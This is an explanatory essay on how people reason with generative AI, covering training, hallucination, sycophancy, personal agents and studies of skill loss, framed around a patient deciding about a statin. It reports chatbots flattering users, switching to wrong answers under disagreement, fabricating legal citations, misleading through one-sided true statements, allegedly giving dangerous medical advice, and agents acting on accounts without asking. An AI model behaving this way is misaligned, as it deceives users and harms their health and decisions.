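# Thinking with generative AI: how people and AI systems reason together, and what happens when the AI misleads

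## What is different about thinking with a generative AI?

Generative AI is software that creates new text, images or other content in response to a request. People mostly reason with large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text how passages tend to continue. They use these models through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, where they ask a question in ordinary language, read the reply, and object to it or ask for more. *Joint cognition* is remembering, reasoning or deciding to which both a person and an AI contribute. The term leaves open whose mind the thinking belongs to.

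Suppose a 58-year-old woman's doctor has recommended a statin, a daily drug that lowers cholesterol. She feels well, she has heard that statins can cause muscle pain, and her next appointment is two weeks away. She has to decide whether to take the drug, so over several evenings she asks a chatbot what her blood test means, how much the statin would help her, and whether changing her diet would work instead.

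The patient is invented, but her situation is common. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. They found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, including 22% who use them for information about treatments and 15% for help deciding whether to see a doctor. In March, KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found a similar figure of 32% for use over the past year. Still, YouGov found that only 8% of Americans turn to AI first for health information, compared with 24% who start with a search engine and 22% who start with a professional.

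In the Pew survey, 47% of users called the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% called it unhelpful. These figures measure satisfaction, and a patient who comes away with a false belief may be as satisfied as one who has learned something. Some people also act on the advice alone. In a Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said it had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider, though some of those visits may well have been unnecessary. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes lawsuits that allege more serious harm. A Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment, and the family of a Seattle woman who died of epilepsy after tapering off her medication alleges that its advice was dangerous and inaccurate. These are the plaintiffs' claims, but both concern decisions very like the patient's.

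### Thinking with tools and with other people

People have long used notebooks, calculators, search engines and conversations with each other to help them think. Psychologists call part of this habit *cognitive offloading*. The standard definition, by Risko and Gilbert, is physical action that reduces what a task requires of the mind. Examples in *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) include counting on the fingers, setting a reminder and tilting the head to read rotated text. According to *Offloading items from memory*, people who are allowed to write things down do reliably better on tasks that strain working memory than people who are not.

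The review *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* reports that people offload more mental work to a device when it responds quickly and takes fewer steps to use. A chatbot is fast and takes very few steps, and it can also do more kinds of work than older tools could. Someone with a calculator still has to decide which sum to do, whereas the patient can type one line and have the chatbot search for evidence, read it, weigh benefit against harm and word the conclusion.

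*Distributed cognition* is a broader idea than offloading, which involves one person and one task. It holds that some cognitive processes run across several people and objects, and that researchers should study them at that level. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) argue in *Distributed Cognition* that a process is cognitive because of how its parts work together, wherever those parts are. Their cases include the bridge of a ship and the cockpit of an airliner. They report that pilots rarely think of airspeed as a number. Instead, pilots use the needle's position on a round dial to see at once how their actual speed relates to the speed they want. When manufacturers replaced the dial with a digital tape, the display still showed the speed but lost the feature that pilots had relied on. A new tool can therefore change how people think even when it supplies the same information.

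Other people can be part of such a system. The philosopher Lucy Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, gives the example of a long-married couple who piece together a past event, each adding details and correcting the other's. On Osler's view, distribution comes in degrees. It increases with how much information passes back and forth, how easily the person can reach the resource, how much she trusts it, and how closely it is tailored to her. A metro map used on a short visit to a city ranks low, and a notebook that someone carries everywhere and consults automatically ranks high. A chatbot that keeps notes on the patient and answers at any hour could rank very high. Whether a resource that ranks this high becomes part of the person's mind is a separate and much disputed question.

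### How a language model produces an answer

Developers train a language model on a vast amount of text until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024), the philosopher Andy Clark explains that such a system is called "generative" because it has learned enough of the regularities in its data to create plausible new examples of that data.

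Plausible text is often true, because much of what people write is true and because facts that many writers repeat leave a strong pattern. The effect of statins on cholesterol is one such fact. But the result of a small trial may appear in only one document, and a wrong number can then fit the sentence as smoothly as the right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is enough to explain fabrication, the confident false content often called hallucination. When nothing in the training separates true statements from false ones, a model will produce some false ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result by Xu and colleagues, who prove that no language model can avoid such errors on every possible input. Because the proof concerns all possible inputs, it does not show how often a model will be wrong about a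 particular topic, such as statins.

The second stage is training on human approval. People compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers they favoured more likely. This is a large part of why a chatbot answers the patient's question instead of merely continuing her text. Improvements in AI increasingly come from work after the initial training, including training like this, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. But as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes, raters demonstrably prefer answers that agree with them. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or validate what the user says at the expense of accuracy.

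Developers have a second reason to produce overconfident models, which is that most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that these tests score models as schools often score pupils, with no penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p*, and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is the better choice even at one chance in twenty. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, the expected score of a guess becomes *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, guessing is better only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing how the leading tests are scored. Larger models have some of the ability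 they would need to respond to such a change. Kadavath and colleagues, whose results *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also reports, found that these models estimate fairly well how likely their answers are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

The last stage happens when the patient presses enter. The chatbot's software sends the model her question along with other text, which can include instructions from the company running the service, stored notes from earlier conversations, retrieved documents such as web pages or medical records, and the conversation so far. All of this affects which words the model is likely to produce.

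*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how much a chatbot's instructions matter. In an experiment, participants tried to work out a hidden rule behind sets of three numbers, with a chatbot supplying new sets. The researchers used the same model, GPT-5.1, for every chatbot and varied its instructions. If a participant guessed that the numbers increase by two, one set of instructions called for an example such as 8-10-12, which fits the guess, and another for an example such as 2-8-14, which refutes it. Both examples obeyed the true rule, that all three numbers are even. Someone who sees only one of these conversations has little chance of telling which instructions the chatbot was given.

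Memory and documents can make an answer much better because they let the model use facts about a particular patient instead of what is typical of patients. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that US users could connect their medical records, and said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. The answer also depends on the quality of the records. OpenAI warns that they may be incomplete or out of date, and that a medication may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. The model can then reason well about a drug interaction that the patient is not at risk of having. The company reports that each of its GPT-5.6 models did better than GPT-5.5 on a test of difficult health tasks, but it still tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should verify important information.

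### Generative, adaptive and able to mislead

Three properties of these systems matter most for joint cognition. The first is that they are *generative*. The answer did not exist before the patient asked for it, so neither she nor any editor or earlier reader could have checked it. Batista and Griffiths contrast this with search engines, which select from existing text. A hospital's page about statins has an author and past readers who could have complained about it. The patient can still check a chatbot's claims one at a time, but that takes much of the effort she was trying to save.

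Even with a notebook, an earlier chance to check helps less than one might hope. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* describes experiments in which researchers slipped extra items into the external stores that participants were using to remember things. The participants rarely noticed, and often later remembered the inserted items as if they had been there all along.

The systems are also *adaptive*, because the reply depends on the user's wording, history and stated opinions. "How much would a statin help me?" and "I'd rather not take a statin, can I fix this with diet?" may get answers that lean in different directions. The wording of a search also skews its results. Leung and Urminsky, whose work Batista and Griffiths discuss, found that people often search for something like "caffeine health risks" when they want to know how caffeine affects health, and do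 not correct for the skewed results. But a search engine adapts only the choice of pages, while a chatbot can adapt the explanation itself, including its tone and the order of its arguments. Much of this is useful, since the patient gets an explanation at her own level that accounts for her allergies.

It becomes a problem when her opinion changes what the reply presents as fact. Among the studies that Batista and Griffiths collect, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that when a user simply said something like "I believe the answer is X", models agreed with the wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. Fanous and colleagues (2025) found that models answering medical and mathematical questions switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. The two tests measured different things, on models that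 are now more than a year old, so neither figure is the rate the patient would encounter today. But they show that a user's opinion alone can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Finally, the systems are *able to mislead*, meaning here that they can cause false belief or unjustified confidence by any route, whether or not anyone intends it. A reply may contain a plain error, such as a misread unit in the blood test. It may also contain fabrications, and the best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*. Osler recounts that a New York attorney used ChatGPT for legal research and the resulting brief contained citations and quotations that did not exist. A reply may flatter, praising the patient for questioning her doctor when her question rests on a misunderstanding. It may also deceive, which means misleading in a way that is aimed at producing a false belief, or that some process has selected because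 it produces one. Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent.

A reply can also mislead with true statements. Naheed Ali, a physician whom Tanatarova interviewed, gives the example of someone who asks which supplements help with constant tiredness. The likely reply lists iron, B12 and vitamin D, but doesn't mention thyroid problems, sleep apnea or depression. Or suppose the drug would lower the patient's risk of a heart attack over ten years from 8 in 100 to 6 in 100. "It cuts your risk by a quarter" and "98 people in 100 will see no difference" are both fair descriptions, but she could easily accept the drug after reading one and refuse it after reading the other. Looking up each claim would expose a citation to a trial that does not exist, but not a one-sided selection of true statements.

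### How a chatbot compares with older partners in thought

None of the three properties is new by itself. A colleague also comes up with answers on the spot, adjusts them to the listener, and can be wrong, flattering or dishonest.

| | Who wrote the content? | Does it change with the user? | Can the user check it? | Whose interests shape it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | The user | Only when the user edits it | Yes, at any time, though people miss altered entries | The user's |
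| Search engine | Many outside authors | The selection and order change; the pages mostly do not | Yes, by comparing pages and their authors | The authors', the advertisers' and the search company's |
| Human colleague | The colleague, on the spot | Yes | Partly, by asking for reasons and knowing the colleague's record | The colleague's own, and often an employer's |
| Chatbot | The model, on request | Yes, with wording, history and stated opinions | Mostly afterwards, claim by claim | The developer's, those of any business that pays or instructs it, and the user's |

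The chatbot is unusual in being as flexible as a colleague and as convenient as a notebook. The patient's doctor has examined her and is professionally accountable for bad advice, but isn't available to answer a ninth question in a row at midnight. Osler describes a dual function: people use the chatbot as a tool for thinking and also respond to it as a kind of other person. This matters because another person's agreement is ordinarily a reason to be more confident. When a husband remembers a holiday the same way his wife does, for example, she has some reason to trust her memory more. A chatbot's agreement can feel the same to the patient even if it is based only on what she typed a minute earlier.

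The question of interests has become more pressing with personal agents, AI systems that act through a user's own accounts. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up within about six weeks, that a quarter of them use it daily, and that shopping is its most common use. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, which gives the company a stake in whether the user buys, whereas a notebook's manufacturer has no stake in what anyone writes down. OpenAI says that it does not use connected health records, or conversations that draw on them, to target advertising.

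OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases, and on December 2 the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says they learn what matters to the user and find ways to help before the user asks. With an ordinary chatbot, a patient reads the answer and decides whether to act on it, so she has a chance to catch a mistake. An agent with access to her email could cancel a follow-up appointment or order a supplement, and her only chance to catch the mistake beforehand would be when the agent had to ask for her approval. ChatGPT's health feature asks by default before using her connected records, but she can turn those requests off by choosing to always allow access.

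## How does the division of mental work change, and what happens to the skills handed over?

The patient deciding about a statin has to frame the question, generate options, gather evidence, draw an inference from it, check the result and decide. She can hand over each of these steps separately. People rarely follow them in order, and often return to the question when they find surprising evidence, but listing the steps makes it easier to see which ones a chatbot takes over and which ones remain for the person.

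| Step | In the statin decision | What the chatbot can take over | What the patient keeps or gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Asking about her own ten-year risk, and not about cholesterol in general | Suggesting questions she had not thought of | Explaining what matters to her, and noticing when the reply answers a different question |
| Generating options | A statin, a lower dose, a new diet, waiting and retesting | Most of it | Noticing that an option is missing |
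| Gathering evidence | Finding trials and guidelines | Nearly all of it | Supplying facts that only she has, such as how she reacted to an earlier drug |
| Drawing the inference | Weighing fewer heart attacks against possible muscle pain | Nearly all of it | Following the argument well enough to object |
| Checking | Looking up figures, asking a pharmacist | Some of it, though a model may repeat its own mistake | Most of it, on material she did not write |
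| Deciding | Taking the drug or not | A recommendation | The choice and its consequences |

Some of the work in the last column is new. As Adhikari (2026) notes in *Doom Researching*, users of generative AI must decide what to ask, whether the answer is adequate, how much to trust it, when to stop and how to combine it with everything else they know. Stopping is hard because, unlike a pile of articles, a chatbot never runs out of comparisons to offer, and each answer raises caveats that invite another question. Adhikari describes spending hours on such questions for a thesis, with a vivid feeling of having researched something but little writing to show for it. The paper offers a conceptual model based on one person's experience, without measurements, but the patient could easily lose four evenings the same way.

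Records of real conversations roughly show which steps people hand over. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In about 47% of them, the student gave an instruction and took the output with minimal engagement. The students mostly delegated creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%), and much less often simpler kinds of thinking. Fan points out that earlier tools took over lower-order work such as arithmetic, and schools adapted by teaching more of the higher-order work that machines could not do. The records end with the chatbot's last reply, so they don't show whether the student then checked the output or pasted it straight into an essay.

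### From producing to checking

The best-known evidence that people's work moves from producing answers to checking them comes from a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues. They asked 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist largely of handling information, about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. The workers reported less mental effort when they used it, and the more confidence they had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. According to *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026), a review of this literature, they also described a shift from solving problems to verifying the AI's output and integrating it into their own work.

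The survey can't establish from that last result that trust makes people stop thinking, though this may be partly true. People may well use AI with most confidence on easy tasks where it rarely fails, such as rewording an email, and these need little critical thinking anyway. Workers also reported their own effort from memory, and Trattner (2026) observes in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that such reports of experience do not demonstrate a loss of skill.

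Screen recordings are better evidence of where the time goes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) watched recordings of programmers working with and without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant spent much less time actively writing code and more time writing requests and reading the responses. Some spent up to 11 minutes of a 35-minute session writing requests. On average, the group with the assistant did not finish significantly faster. Outside such experiments, there is little evidence. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the move towards checking and oversight is so far barely visible in labour-market data.

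Even when AI leaves people with more work to check, they may not check it. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, by Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), follows 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria through a semester in which teams of four or five designed and built a web application. The teachers intended AI to write routine code so that the students would have more time for architecture, the high-level design that determines how the parts of a system fit together.

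Many students were new to the programming language and tools and had only two weeks to design the system and two more to build it, so they used AI to get started. When the researchers asked in focus groups whether AI had made their architectural decisions, students repeatedly said no. But one had asked AI which files to create for a working backend (the part of the application that runs on the server) and what to put in them. How the work is divided among those files is largely the backend's architecture, so in asking for code, the student had also handed over the design without noticing.

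Relying on the AI then led students to rely on it more. They could not judge code they did not understand, and when it broke, the quickest option was to ask the AI for a fix, which added more code they did not understand. One student described changing something, getting a new error, and not knowing whether this was progress. Asked what they did with output they could not validate, one student said "I would try to keep going" and another "Cross your fingers", while four more nodded. The researchers connect this with *cognitive surrender*, a term for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Students also spoke of shame and of feeling disconnected from the project, which the researchers interpret as giving them even less reason to go back and learn what they had skipped.

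The students who broke out of the loop or never entered it either already knew the technologies or realised that they did not and learned them. A lecture and a lab on working with AI, and a longer building period in the second half, seem to have helped. In these accounts, knowledge came first, and a student who understood the tools could then edit the AI's plan before it wrote any code. Cassee and colleagues deliberately do not count how many students fell into each pattern, and several students described both. They also left out teams with serious conflicts. The study therefore can't establish how common the loop is, though it describes in unusual detail how one forms. Surveys like the one by Lee and colleagues may miss this surrender, because it came out only when the students talked and wrote in their own words, and not in their answers to standard rating questions.

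### Where checking is cheap

Mathematics in 2026 went very differently. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra, concerns polynomial maps, which take a few numbers and compute the same number of new ones by adding and multiplying. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity that can be calculated at any point. If it is not zero at some point, the map can be undone near that point, because different inputs there always give different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the original everywhere.

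On July 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a map of three variables for which this fails. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that was at work on the problem during the football World Cup final, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026). The third of the map's three outputs is

2*z*₁ − 3*z*₁²*z*₂ − *z*₁³*z*₃.

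For the input (0, 0, −1/4) this is 0. For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also 0. The other two outputs agree as well, so both inputs lead to (−1/4, 0, 0), and the map can't be undone because that output doesn't determine the input. The remaining step is to show that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which Cook (2026) calls "a tedious but simple calculus exercise" in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*. The same day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, a proof in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Others posted checks in a similar program, Lean.

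None of these checks depends on trusting the AI, so a mathematician who believes that language models are wrong nine times out of ten could still accept this answer.

The check doesn't show why the map works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao writes that the map in its original form looks like "a massive miracle". For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, far more than the 120 coefficients in a general polynomial of that degree, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Tao then rebuilds the example from a familiar fact, that multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, with the other two multiplied to form the quadratic. Three different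 pairs therefore give the same cubic, which is why the map sends three different inputs to a single output (the third is (−1, 3/2, 13/2)). Tao confirmed one step of the construction by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it. Tao also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

The six steps were clearly separate in this case. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, prompted the question, and the model did work that led to the map. The checking was done with software and short calculations, and people then worked to understand the result. They could take their time because nothing depended on their understanding being complete.

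People can separate checking from trust in this way only when they have a test that takes much less effort than finding the answer and doesn't rely on whoever found it. The patient can test small parts of her problem like this, such as whether a cited trial exists, but not whether the chatbot weighed the right evidence. The software students could run their code to see whether it crashed, but a poor design wouldn't show until much later, when somebody tried to change the program. Where no such test exists, checking depends on the judgment of the person doing it, which is a skill.

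### Three different losses

"AI makes people lose their skills" can mean at least three things, and studies of one often turn up as evidence for another.

The simplest effect is that people do worse once the AI is gone. Trattner's term for this is the *tool-removal cost*, the difference between performance with and without the tool, measured right after a period of practice. Every useful tool has one. An accountant is slower without a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet may not have changed the accountant at all.

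Failure to learn is a different matter. Here the person never acquires a skill that she would have acquired by doing the work herself. To detect it, researchers have to compare people with each other, on new problems, after a delay and without AI. Trattner proposes such a measure for judging whether claims are true, the *epistemic transfer effect*:

effect = average of (*Y*ₐ − *Y*ₖ)

where *Y*ₐ is a person's later unaided accuracy after practising with AI, and *Y*ₖ is what that person's accuracy would have been after some other activity *k*. No one can do both, so researchers assign people at random and compare the groups' averages. The result depends heavily on *k*. Suppose that people who practised with AI later judge 65% of new claims correctly, people who practised without it 70%, and people who did no extra practice 60%. The effect is then −5 points compared with ordinary practice and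 +5 compared with none. "AI harms learning" and "AI helps learning" would both be accurate headlines. Suppose also that, right after practising, the AI group scores 85% with the tool switched on and 68% with it off. Its tool-removal cost is then 17 points, which reveals nothing about either comparison.

The third loss is the ability to check the AI's answers. This differs from the ability to do the work, because people can often recognise a bad answer to a question they could not have answered themselves. A patient who could never design a drug trial may still notice that a trial included only men. Someone who keeps this ability can make good use of an AI for work she can no longer do, because she can still notice when it fails.

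### What students learn with AI

The most cited trial is by Bastani and colleagues (2025), who randomly assigned about a thousand high-school mathematics students to practise with or without GPT-4. In Fan's summary, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A third group used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold solutions. Their practice scores were 127% higher than those of students without AI, and the researchers could not detect any deficit on the exam. Changing the instructions therefore seems to have removed most of the harm. But despite their much higher practice scores, these students apparently did no better on the exam than students who had practised without AI.

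In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. Because students began using AI at different times, the researchers could compare how results changed after students started with how they changed over the same period for students who had not started. Homework scores rose by 18%, and the average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Within six months, however, scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. Scores on the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full drop took about two years to appear.

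These effects are very large, but nobody assigned the students to use AI. The Decoder notes that students reported their own start dates, and the method assumes that users and non-users would otherwise have developed alike. That assumption would fail if, for example, a student took up AI because they were losing interest in school, since their exam results might have fallen anyway. The pattern of losses suggests that the way students used AI mattered. Strömberg and colleagues found the losses concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework exceptionally fast and with high scores, as one would expect if a chatbot was doing it. Users who spent about as long on homework as students without AI lost little.

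Fan reports that Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, examined 3.2 million interactions on an online mathematics platform. They found that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems that AI can solve. The students' later results on those problems fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones.

Not every result fits this pattern. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, some with AI and some without. All then took tests unaided. The students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th to the 61st percentile. In the October revision of the paper, Contractor and Reyes report that a smaller gain remained a week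 later. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

A difference in who does the thinking would explain much of this disagreement. Psychologists have long known that practice that feels harder, because the learner has to recall things and correct mistakes, often produces more durable learning. A chatbot that removes the difficulty would then remove part of the learning. Fan considers this explanation strong but not yet established, because in studies like that of Contractor and Reyes the students chose how to use the AI, and the more motivated ones may have chosen to ask for explanations. A trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026) partly avoids this problem by fixing the roles. Its 968 participants practised empathic communication themselves while the AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a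 big gain. This shows that people can learn a lot with AI when it leaves the task to them, but empathic communication is quite different from algebra.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin's experiment shows most closely what people lose when they hand work to AI. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, nearly all with at least four years of experience. Trio is a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

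The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap the paper reports as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. This fits the recordings, in which the typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out their causes, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. To resolve errors specific to Trio, people had to understand how it works. Several members of the AI group said afterwards that they felt they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

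The researchers sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
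| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the exact scores mean little. Still, people who kept asking the AI to diagnose and fix their errors were both the slowest and the least informed, even though they were more active than those who had it write everything. It made no notable difference whether people pasted the AI's code or typed it out by hand.

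Participants spent only an hour with a new library, which is a short time for measuring a skill, and were paid $150 however much they learned. They also used an older kind of chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from agents, which do the work with even less involvement from the user.

Skilled people may be better able to avoid the problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) examines the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Practice patterns that suggested reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests that prohibit AI. Yao interprets this to mean that qualifying for such contests screens out people who let AI replace their practice.

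### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes of working with AI. They gave online participants a series of fraction problems and gave some of them GPT-5 in a sidebar, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. Participants who had had the AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

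Much of that gap may have been an artefact of how participants were excluded. Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying from the AI. The exclusions and the attention check removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, so the comparison was partly between a filtered group and an unfiltered one. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 667 new participants, testing their ability before anyone saw the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. This fairer comparison still showed an effect on performance, about a third of its original size, but did not support the claim about persistence in the group as a whole.

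Within the AI group, the 61% of participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. These groups had done equally well on the ability test, which makes it less likely that only the weaker participants asked for answers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles, where people who requested AI help did worse after it was removed.

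Liu and colleagues mostly measured the simplest of the three losses. The participants already knew how to work with fractions, and a person who has just been given every answer may need a few minutes to get back into the habit of working. No one tested them the next day. They also received the same pay however many problems they solved, so skipping problems was reasonable. Karny and colleagues (2024), whom Trattner cites, looked for a decline after assistance in a different decision-making task and detected none.

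### Can experts lose what they already know?

The most discussed evidence that existing skill can decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at several centres that had introduced an AI system to point out suspicious spots. They compared procedures done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the AI caused this drop, the doctors missed growths in six of every hundred patients that they would previously have found.

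The result is a good reason to run a better study, but it is too weak to show that AI made these doctors worse at spotting growths. The study compared two periods without random assignment, and Margondai and colleagues list the objections that followed. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is a sign of how carefully they looked. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

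An essay-writing study from MIT has received more attention than its evidence justifies. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. Connectivity between brain regions was weakest in those using the model, and 83% of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. In a published comment, Kohrs and colleagues (2026) document problems in the study's analysis and reporting. Even if the measurements are sound, neither result shows lasting damage, because people who do less of the work would be expected to show weaker brain activity during the task and to struggle to quote sentences they did not compose.

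Direct evidence about the ability to check AI is even scarcer. The clearest example is the debugging gap in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, because people supervising AI-written code have to find its errors, but it concerns a skill that people didn't develop rather than one they lost. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026) in which people discussed claims with an AI and judged whether the claims were true. Participants judged better with the AI's help, but their accuracy before getting help in each session did not measurably improve over the weeks, and their accuracy on new items just after using the AI declined. The study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom could explain the decline. Alam notes that a weaker ability to evaluate would be the hardest loss for users to detect, since they would need that ability to notice it.

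### Is it bad to lose a skill?

Even if some of these losses are real, one could reply that people have long handed skills over to tools, mostly to their benefit. Few people can still do long division quickly, but this seldom matters because calculators work. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That last result may partly reflect people giving up computers as their minds fail, but it hardly supports the idea that tools damage the mind.

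I think the reply is right about calculators, and it holds for any tool that is dependable, is available when people need it, and takes over something they don't need for anything else. Generative AI often fails the first condition. A calculator that gets one sum right will get the next one right too, but a chatbot can be right about what statins do to cholesterol and wrong about a small trial, in the same confident tone. Good answers to one kind of question are therefore weak evidence that it will be right about another, and users need a way to catch its errors. In the case of the Jacobian conjecture, a calculation catches any error, so a mathematician who could never have found the map loses nothing by relying on it. In most other cases, users need judgment, which they may have built up by doing the work they now hand over.

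The third condition fails most clearly for beginners. An experienced engineer who stops writing routine code still knows what good code looks like. The Victoria students had not yet learned this, and having AI write the code took away their chance to learn it. As a result, they could not take on the supervising role that was supposed to replace writing code.

Losing a skill can still matter when the tool that replaces it is highly dependable. Autopilots rarely fail, but pilots have to take over when they do. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that airline pilots' hand-flying skills held up well with little practice, but their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next deteriorated. Margondai and colleagues treat this research as the best-established model of how automation affects skill. Pilots need the skills that deteriorated when the automation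 stops working, but they get fewer chances to practise them as it becomes more reliable.

Unlike the pilot, the patient is not losing a skill, because she could not read a trial report before she had a chatbot. She may even learn some of that skill by asking for explanations. She was always going to rely on someone else, most likely her doctor, to catch a serious mistake, so the reply holds for her only as long as that doctor can still catch one without the AI.

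## Do a person and an AI together reason better than either alone?

The patient may reason better about statins with a chatbot than without one, even if the chatbot alone would have done better still. *Augmentation* means a person with AI does better than the person alone, while *synergy* means the person with AI does better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) argue in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI teams have synergy in mind, since without it they would just use whichever of the two is better.

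One experiment used the same procedure on different tasks and got opposite results. In one task, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI helped them, but they would have done better to copy all of its answers. In another task, classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

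### Picking the right side of a disagreement

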